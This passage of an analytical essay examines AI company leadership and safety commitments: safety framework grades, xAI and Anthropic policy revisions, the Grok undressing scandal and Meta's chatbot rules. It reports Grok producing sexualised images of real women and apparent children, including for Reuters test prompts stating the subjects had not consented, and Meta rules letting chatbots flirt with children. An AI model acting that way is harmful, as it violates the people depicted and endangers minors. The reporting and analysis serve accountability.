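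Both studies concern head nurses, who work close to their staff. An AI company's chief executive is further from its engineers, although one who posts online every day may be more familiar to them than their own department head.

A gap between an executive's words and actions could be worse than silence. Suppose a chief executive writes "don't launch until the filter is tested" before ten launches but enforces the instruction only three times. An engineer who reads it an eleventh time has reason to think there is a 30% chance that it is serious. A second chief executive sends the message only three times and enforces it every time, so engineers believe it. Both enforced the rule three times, but the first can no longer stop a launch just by asking.

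*How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* (2015), a meta-analysis, partly supports this reasoning. It found that a leader's behavioural integrity was more strongly related to trust and employees' job performance than moral integrity was. Its results are consistent with the idea that behavioural integrity both improves employees' attitudes and makes a leader's communication clearer, since employees don't have to guess whether to follow the leader's words or actions.

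An insincere safety message can also discourage staff from being honest. Staff who skip a test to meet a deadline break the rule their leader preaches, so they risk blame if they admit it, even though the leader rewards meeting the deadline. They would have less reason to hide the skipped test if the leader had said nothing about safety.

None of these studies directly compared insincere leaders with silent ones. The closest experimental evidence comes from the hospital walk-rounds, where visits by managers who asked about problems slightly lowered nurses' ratings. A gap between a leader's words and actions doesn't always mean the leader is a hypocrite. Halbesleben and colleagues note that an organisation may require its leaders to promote safety without enabling them to follow through. For example, a head of trust and safety may promise victims quick help but have no budget for reviewers.

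### Grading twelve safety frameworks

An AI company's frontier safety framework should be more useful than a page about values, because it is supposed to describe what the company will do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

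Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for moderate detail and up to 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm commitments score higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

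Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%.

One criterion was tone from the top. The researchers discuss six companies' scores on it, which can be compared with their scores for risk treatment, the group of criteria that covers safeguards, security and continued monitoring.

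| Company | Tone from the top | Risk treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| G42 | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 5% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 27% | 20% |
| Meta | 10% | 20% | 21% |

The four companies with the better tone averaged 23% for risk treatment, compared with 24% for the two with the worse tone. Six companies are too few to rule out a relationship between tone and risk treatment. But xAI, which Elon Musk controls, matched Anthropic on tone and had the lowest risk treatment score of all twelve companies.

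xAI earned its score for tone by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security" and by warning that advanced models could make it easier for people to do harm. It was also unusually good at describing danger. It set out five concrete steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which the researchers considered the best published example. On protecting its models from theft, however, it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scored 0%. A company can describe a danger in detail without committing itself to do anything about it.

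The researchers caution that they graded companies' documents rather than their practices. A company may have strong safeguards but publish little about them, or it may publish promises it doesn't keep. They also checked whether a framework described a process without judging the quality of that process, so a company could earn credit for hiring outside auditors who know too little to find anything.

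The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so xAI's 5% did not predict what happened when people used Grok to undress women in photographs. It shows only that xAI had promised far less than Anthropic, even though anyone judging by their leaders' tone would have rated the two companies equally.

### What xAI changed, and what it left out

xAI's changes to its framework were more informative than the framework's tone. In the February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final August 2025 version, it dropped that commitment and wrote only that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, which would let them read about the safeguards but not necessarily test them.

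Other promises became optional too. In February xAI had committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it wrote that it "may notify" them. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

That order of events looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had passed them. The February document was a draft, and companies do learn that some measures are poorly chosen. xAI published no explanation that would let outsiders tell why it removed the thresholds. SaferAI's researchers also note that a company can simplify its public documents while improving what it does internally.

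Google DeepMind weakened its framework during the same period. It had written that it would update a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) in response to red-teaming and new information about threats. In the next version, it wrote that it "may" do so if it considered that necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Musk's personality can't explain these changes, and competition may have affected both companies.

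The missing safety report for Grok 4 is a clearer case because it concerns what xAI did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers committed to being transparent about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Leading developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, limitations and safety test results. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without one.

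Musk has warned publicly about the dangers of AI since 2014 and has called it more dangerous than nuclear weapons, yet xAI was not among the first companies to publish safety information. This suggests that a chief executive's public concern is not a good predictor of a company's openness about safety. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards were ready, but most leading developers had published some safety information about their most powerful models.

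Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a system card would have helped answer his questions. Hendrycks may well have been right that xAI did the tests, but without the results, outsiders could not judge whether the model was ready for release.

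### What a promise is worth when its author can revise it

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote in the framework that its system implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This commitment was much stronger than a claim to value safety, because keeping it could have been very expensive.

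Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason: the total danger from AI depends on every developer, so if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

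In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the old policy also created a bad incentive. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached a new danger threshold, it had to introduce costly safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason not to make the declaration, much as BP's refinery managers had a reason to watch injuries instead of leaks.

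In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI developer are worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

The original promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote, broadened in the policy's second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They say Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct it.

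Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest, weaker policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome two additions. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, and every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why it has decided to continue. But Anthropic sets the goals itself, calls them "not hard commitments" and judges its own progress. Independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

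This kind of honesty improves behavioural integrity but doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because a leader can close the gap between words and actions by promising less as well as by doing more. Staff and outsiders now have a more accurate idea of what to expect from Anthropic, but they no longer have a commitment that might have stopped a dangerous model. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they already doubted that it would pause.

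Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while its competitors continued. The prospect alone was enough for the company to withdraw the promise, so the episode doesn't show how it would have acted if the situation had arisen.

If a company can revise its own promise, it has a financial reason to keep it only when breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose abandoning a promise to pause would cost a company $300 million in lost trust, staff and customers. If the company cares only about money, it will pause when that would cost $100 million in sales, but not when it would cost $2 billion. Such a promise can prevent violations that would save the company little money, but not the ones that would save it a lot, which worry people most.

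Anthropic's record fits this reasoning fairly well. The promise in its old policy influenced the company, but only to a limited extent. Under that policy, Anthropic built protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, including filters and tighter security, which took considerable effort. In 2026 it kept these protections and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do, but it dropped future obligations whose cost it could not predict.

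Anthropic explained its change at length, but xAI did not explain its own. Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons for several versions of the policy, which make smaller changes easy to find. Outsiders need these comparisons because Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

### Which statements carry information?

Outsiders can learn something about a company from a statement only if careless companies are less likely to make it. Suppose 100 companies handle misuse well and 100 handle it badly. If 90 of the good ones and 80 of the bad ones announce that they take safety seriously, a company that makes the announcement has a 53% chance of being good, up from 50%. If 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones promise to publish outsiders' test results, a company that makes the promise has an 80% chance of being good.

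A leader who openly dismisses safety rules may reveal more than one who praises them. Almost every company praises safety, so praise does little to distinguish them. Open contempt is rarer, and a leader who cared about safety would have little reason to express it. Such contempt is still only a clue, since some leaders say provocative things about rules that their companies follow.

Informative promises are specific enough for someone to notice when the company breaks them. The head of the photo-editing company could say that it "won't tolerate abuse", and no later event would clearly contradict that. But if the company promised to delay any launch in which testers got past the filter more than once in 100 attempts, a single test could show whether it had kept its word. None of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% for setting measurable targets like this for misuse safeguards.

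A costly promise is also more credible, because a leader who doesn't mean it will hesitate to make it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would use money it could have spent on its products. Legal penalties can also make a promise more costly to break. California can now fine large AI developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. That fine is small for such a company, and the law could even encourage developers to promise less.

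Outsiders must be able to check a company's safety promise without relying on the company's own account. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company that controls publication can invite five teams to test its filter and release only the most flattering report. In July 2025, after Grok 4 repeated some of the offensive behaviour of an earlier version, xAI gave a small example of better practice by publishing the details of its changes to the model's instructions. This was more useful than its apology, though outsiders could not tell from the instructions alone whether the fix worked.

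Executives' statements to staff are often more informative than their statements to the public, because staff see what happens next. If a chief executive tells forty engineers that Thursday's launch will be postponed unless the filter passes its test, the engineers will know by Friday whether that was true, while investors and journalists may never learn that there was a test. If the chief executive misled them, the engineers will be less likely to believe later instructions.

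Outsiders rarely see these internal messages unless someone leaks them or a court obtains them. Companies can make it easier for staff to correct what the public is told. In the version of its policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic promised to provide an anonymous channel for reporting violations and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly. A company could go further by letting an independent organisation ask its employees each year whether management's actions on misuse match its words, and publish the answers by department.

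## What happened at xAI when Grok was used to undress people?

xAI's rules already banned much of what users did with its chatbot, Grok, in the winter of 2025–26. The company's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic images of real people and any sexualisation of children, according to Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report. Even so, researchers estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

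xAI also owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and Elon Musk controls both. Grok has a public account on X. A user who saw a stranger's photo there could tag the account and ask it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered photo as a public reply. The woman might then find the picture directly under her own post.

### Before December 2025

Musk left his job in the US government in May 2025 and began spending long hours at xAI's offices. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that in meeting after meeting, Musk championed a new metric he called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with Grok.

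This metric, like a bonus based on weekly users, makes refusals look bad. Suppose a user asks Grok to undress a classmate. If Grok refuses, the user leaves after 20 seconds. If it complies, the user stays for ten minutes asking for variations, and the company records 600 seconds, just as it would for ten minutes of homework help.

In spring 2025, xAI asked employees who trained Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and disturbing content, and the Post obtained a copy. xAI had originally told staff to skip such content when they labelled Grok's outputs, so the model wouldn't learn to produce it, but two people said that rule had changed by the summer. Someone who worked on the image generator said they were told they could label AI-made nudes. The same person often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

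A company can train a model on sexual material without wanting it to undress real people. Musk has said that Grok's adult setting allows some nudity of "imaginary adult humans", which is a different product. But a model that has learned to draw convincing nudes can also undress a person in an uploaded photo, so the company depends on a filter that can tell real people from invented ones. The new labelling rule made that filter more important, whatever xAI intended.

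xAI had few people to work on safeguards. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that its AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so preventing image abuse also depended on a few senior leaders elsewhere in the company. Three of these leaders announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety in the later stages of training, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Neither report gives their reasons for leaving, so the departures are evidence that xAI lost expertise, but not necessarily that the three left in protest.

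Two people told the Post that X's own safety staff repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. X normally caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, but a newly edited photo would not be in it.

xAI also had a public warning in June 2025, when a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views. But in August Musk posted that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. One unnamed source told Gold that Musk met with staff from several xAI teams shortly before the December surge and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator.

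### Image editing arrives on X

In December xAI added its editing tools to X, so anyone with an account could alter a picture. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the launch to 29 December. Some users had already been asking the Grok account for such edits. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that the trend may have begun with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as advertising. Almost immediately, other users made the same requests about women who did not appear to have consented.

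The number of images then rose quickly. In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images posted by Grok in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day, about 14 times as many. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

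### Where the figure of 3 million comes from

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, and that 101 of these (0.5% of the sample) probably showed children. Applying those rates to all the images gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

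Sampling error has little effect on the first figure because the sample was so large. It has more effect on the second, which is based on a count of 101. That count has a margin of error of about a fifth either way, so the sample is consistent with anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 images of children.

Sorting errors could matter more than chance. If the AI tool wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000 as showing a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. The tool could also have missed some real cases. A spokesperson for the center told South West Londoner that its sample was "manually reviewed", so people may have checked what the tool flagged. That would remove many of the false alarms.

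According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the center counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photos of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. Some of the 3 million images were probably adverts by willing performers or jokes such as Musk's picture of himself. The estimate measures how much sexualised material Grok posted, and the number of victims is unknown.

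Other counts using different methods also found abuse on a large scale. The Times had two AI models examine 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and children and covers nine days instead of 11. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day.

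This agreement is useful because the center and Musk are old opponents. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was still pending in January 2026. A reader who distrusts the center can rely on the Times's lower figure and still conclude that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

### What Musk posted and what his companies did

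Musk commented on the images on 2 January, while they were spreading (Reuters, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026). On 14 January, xAI restricted Grok's generation of sexually explicit images (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). The same day, Musk said he was unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors (Reuters, *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*).

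| Date | Musk's posts | What X or xAI did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Shares Grok's pictures of himself in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body | No restriction reported | Conger and colleagues |
| 1 January | | An xAI employee tells a worried user that the team is looking into tighter guardrails | Gold |
| 2 January | Replies with laugh-cry emojis to bikini edits of famous people | | Reuters |
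| 3 January | Warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it | X's safety account lists its usual measures: removing illegal content, suspending accounts and working with the police | Gold |
| 6 January | | X's head of product announces record engagement, without mentioning the images | Conger and colleagues |
| 9 January | | Restricts image editing to paying users | Engadget |
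| 14 January | Says he knows of no "naked underage images" made by Grok | Announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | Reuters, Kapoor |

The first restriction, which limited the feature to paying users, came on 8 January according to the Times and 9 January according to Engadget. Both dates are more than a week after Musk's bikini picture.

Conger and colleagues write that interest in Grok's image editing "exploded" on the day Musk shared that picture. His post showed his enormous audience what the tool could do and that its owner found it funny. But if the new feature launched on 29 December, the launch and the post were only two days apart, and the press soon gave the trend more publicity, so it is unclear how much of the 14-fold rise Musk caused. The requests had begun before his post, so he amplified a trend that already existed.

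His first recorded warning, posted on 3 January, was aimed at users. He treated Grok as a neutral tool, like a camera, whose maker is not responsible for the pictures. That comparison is weak because Grok either carries out or refuses each request, and xAI decides which requests Grok refuses.

The company had a commercial reason to act slowly. Grok had been dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, but in early January it rose into the top ten, and Musk boasted about it. According to figures the Post obtained from the research firm Sensor Tower, average daily downloads were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December. News coverage of the scandal may have attracted new users.

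### The two restrictions

xAI said it limited image editing to paying users to stop anonymous people from abusing it. This makes some sense, since a payment card makes a user easier to trace, and the Times found that the number of images fell significantly. Critics replied that the company was now charging for the abuse. The limit also had gaps. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and undress people.

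On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account, for all users, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would prevent people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear on X, but only in places where such images are illegal. xAI promised to do the same in the separate Grok app.

The second part follows what Musk calls Grok's operating principle, to obey the law of each country or state. Under this principle, a woman's lack of consent matters only where the law requires consent, so a user in one country may be unable to make a picture that a user across the border can make of the same woman.

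### What reporters could still make

The Times found that after the block, the Grok account on X mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Grok app and website still produced sexual content in private.

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters journalists tested Grok after the announcement. They wrote prompts that imitated real abuse, and often told Grok that the person in the photo had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

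Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be due to chance. The reporters also chose prompts to look for failures, so neither figure measures how often Grok complied with ordinary users. The tests do show that getting such an image took no special skill, since Grok produced them even when the reporters had told it outright that they were doing something wrong.

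A reporter for The Verge then tried photos of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothes from them for free in the app, on X and on its website, where he didn't need an account. xAI may have blocked the requests that caused the scandal, which were mostly about women, without addressing the underlying problem.

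The problem continued after the winter. In June 2026, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* reported on hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent. The files were undated, so some may have been older than the restrictions. That October, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin showed at a public hearing that Grok could make a sexualised image of her within seconds, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

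### The company's explanation

Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images", which was a narrower denial than it may have sounded. The center's estimate of 23,000 includes children in underwear or swimwear, so the estimate and his denial could both be true. But an image of a child can be sexual, and possibly illegal, without nudity. Outsiders cannot tell what Musk had seen, although by 14 January the sexualised images of children had been in the news for almost two weeks.

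He also argued that Grok refuses illegal requests, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. Adversarial prompts are a problem for every developer and may explain some of the worst images, but they don't explain most of what users did. Kapoor gives "remove her clothes" as a typical request, which involves no trick. A filter that lets through such a plain request either failed at its basic task or was never set up to block it.

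xAI later tried to strengthen its safety staff. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it was recruiting for its AI safety team and had advertised new posts, including one for a specialist who would build models to detect abuse and protect children, and one for a manager to deal with law enforcement. These were sensible jobs to create. An advert doesn't show that anyone filled the post, though, or that the person hired could delay a launch.

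The company otherwise said little. It did not answer detailed questions from the Post, and its automated reply to CNN read "Legacy Media Lies". Some news stories quoted an apology from Grok, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that the chatbot had written it at a user's request. xAI had not posted it. A chatbot will apologise if asked, so the apology is not evidence of what xAI's managers knew or intended.

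### Devin Kim's lawsuit

One former employee has made his accusations under his own name. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became a manager, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge in a California state court in June 2026. He says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety.

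According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Kim says in his complaint that Musk expected proper safety testing. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions, rejected Kim's proposals and dismissed him. If that is true, Musk would still have been responsible for checking whether Ba followed the instructions, but failing to check would be a different fault from opposing safeguards himself.

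Kim repeated his account to the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. He testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) adds that Kim quoted his boss as saying that ensuring safety was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. SpaceX's representative, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who appeared only after a subpoena, said under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters she believed this was a lie, but the company may have sent someone who knew little about the matter.

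Kim's claims were untested in June, as eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted, and Kang reports no ruling by mid-October. Kim has a financial interest in having his account believed because he is seeking damages, and a professional interest because he now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI. His reported warnings concerned bombs, biological weapons and discrimination. They are relevant to how xAI treated people who raised objections, but they don't show that he predicted Grok would be used to undress people.

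### How the response scores

xAI responded slowly, measured from the first credible report. The widely seen post of June 2025 is a reasonable starting point because it described the same misuse on a smaller scale.

| Measure | xAI's record |
|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | About seven months, from June 2025 to the announcement of 14 January 2026 |
| Time to contain | About seven months for most public bikini edits of women on X; reporters could still obtain sexualised images of real people elsewhere in Grok after that |
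| Disclosure and help | X removed some images and suspended some accounts, but reports describe no company count of the people affected and no explanation of what failed |
| Tested correction | No company test reported; outside tests found that the fix was incomplete |

A more generous count would put the first delay at two days, from 1 January, when an xAI employee replied to a user's complaint, to 3 January, when X issued a statement. This count requires accepting the statement as an acknowledgement, although X only described its policy on illegal content and did not admit that its own chatbot was producing the pictures. The employee had only promised to look into the problem.

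Removing the pictures should have been easier than preventing new ones, since Grok had posted them from its own account. Yet 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample, or about 29 of the 101, were still on X on 15 January. Engadget reports that other images could still be opened at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts, so a victim who saw that a post was gone could reasonably have thought the picture was too.

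xAI deserves some credit for the January restrictions. They reduced the number of public images while xAI was gaining users, and a company that cared only about usage would have resisted them longer. But xAI imposed them after several governments had begun to investigate, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done without that pressure.

### How strong the evidence is on each route

Musk's public tone is clear from his posts. One day after an xAI employee promised to look into tighter guardrails, Musk was laughing at what Grok had produced without them. Engineers who followed him on X would have seen this. It is harder to find out whether his conduct inside the company weakened the safeguards.

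The evidence on staffing is fairly good. The three departures were public, and Kim's figure of three safety workers agrees with what two people told the Post. The figures may not be independent, because Kim could have been one of the Post's unnamed sources. Nobody has shown whether Musk, Ba or someone else decided to keep the team so small, or whether the company simply hired for other jobs first without anyone deciding it.

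Two unnamed people are the only sources for the name of the target, "user active seconds", and for Musk's enthusiasm about it. The Post did verify written instructions for Grok's AI companions, characters designed for personal and often flirtatious chat. Under one instruction, the character was to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Under another, it was to create a connection that left users "wanting more right now". These instructions make it believable that xAI tried to increase the time users spent with Grok, but there is no public evidence that anyone's bonus depended on that time or that anyone loosened an image filter to increase it.

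Accounts of the warnings from X's safety staff also come mainly from unnamed people, though different news organisations heard similar accounts. Gold cites a November report by The Information that X staff feared the image tool could spread illegal or harmful pictures, and that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on safety. That report appeared before the scandal, so it was not shaped by hindsight. But the Post does not quote the internal messages, so outsiders can't tell how specific the warnings were, who read them or what reply the staff received.

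The evidence is weakest on whether Musk gave direct orders. No published document shows him telling anyone to remove a safeguard against undressing people. The account of his unhappiness at a staff meeting comes from one unnamed source, and disliking restrictions is not the same as ordering staff to drop a particular one. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for bold and unconcerned with giving offence. She spoke on the record, but she was in a custody dispute with Musk and was a target of Grok's images. The messages she describes also concern Grok's general manner.

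### Was xAI just small and in a hurry?

xAI was founded years after its main rivals and was trying to catch up. A young company often hires engineers to build the product first and safety staff later. Its size could explain why it had three safety workers when OpenAI had dozens. It is less clear that it explains the proportion. If Kim's figures are right, 1.5% of the technical staff worked on safety training, and the company could have moved ten more people to that work and still had 187 technical employees for everything else.

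Size also explains what happened before the surge better than what happened after it. Building a good filter takes skilled people and time, but switching off a feature takes very few people. X restricted editing to paying users on 9 January. It could presumably have suspended editing a week earlier while its engineers worked on a fix, and a shortage of staff would have been a reason to do so.

Confusion between X and xAI, which had recently merged, probably contributed too. X's safety staff could not find the right people at xAI, and according to Gold's sources they had almost no oversight of what Grok posted. This can happen even under a careful owner, but Musk was unusually well placed to fix it because he controlled both companies and could have named one person to answer for Grok's posts.

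Commercial pressure is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Grok lagged far behind ChatGPT, and David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies were loosening their limits on images of real people to show they could attract users. Any chief executive of xAI would have felt that pressure. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also competing for users when their systems refused the Reuters prompts, so pressure alone did not make it inevitable that Grok would comply. But those companies were larger and already had far more users, so refusing some requests was less of a risk for them.

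Musk also controlled xAI before, during and after the episode, so there is no period under another leader to compare it with. His conduct is consistent with the company's poor response, and his posts make it hard to believe that he was pressing for stronger safeguards in the first days of January. But xAI's record alone is not enough to determine how much better another owner would have done with the same product, staff and competitors.

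## Do other AI companies show the same pattern?

Musk controlled xAI throughout the Grok episode, so comparing his conduct with another leader's means looking at other companies. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made contested decisions about how people may use their chatbots, and each case offers some evidence about the chief executive's role.

The cases differ in kind. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had rules that let its chatbots flirt with children. That is not strictly misuse, but it shows how leaders treat a safeguard that staff want. OpenAI had to decide what to do about a user who seemed dangerous. Anthropic dealt with criminals, spies, and a government customer that wanted fewer limits.

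### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out what the company's chatbots could say. According to the version carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. One rule allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", as Senator Markey's office quoted it in a letter to Meta.

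Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and later called the inclusion of passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children an error. The document ran to more than 200 pages, so some of the people who approved it may never have read those lines. But the passages went through several departments, and Meta removed them only after Reuters asked about them. Senator Edward Markey had earlier urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots.

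The document does not show what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling owner, knew about the rule. The evidence on him comes from internal emails and messages, described by Reuters in January 2026, that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit accusing Meta of harming children. In early 2024, Meta's child safety staff had objected to plans for romantic chatbots. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than staff had proposed. In March, employees wrote that they had pushed for a control that would let parents switch the chatbots off, and that the managers in charge had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

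Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively, and said the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. This is a fair point, since he seems to have wanted some limits and rejected others. The documents Reuters described also included nothing Zuckerberg had written himself. Employees sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument, so an employee's message about his decision is weaker evidence than his own instruction.

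Even so, this is better evidence of a direct order than anything published about Musk and Grok's image filter. The messages predate the scandal and connect the chief executive to a particular safeguard. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Its staff had apparently asked for such controls almost two years earlier.

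New Mexico has won both phases of the trial so far. In March 2026, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safety measures, including restrictions on AI chatbots. The measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Meta said it would appeal and that it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online".

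The jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Those findings cover much more than AI companions, so the verdict does not settle what Zuckerberg did about chatbots. The cost to Meta is also small so far. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares the combined $942 million with a 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The total equals about six days of that profit.

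### The account OpenAI banned

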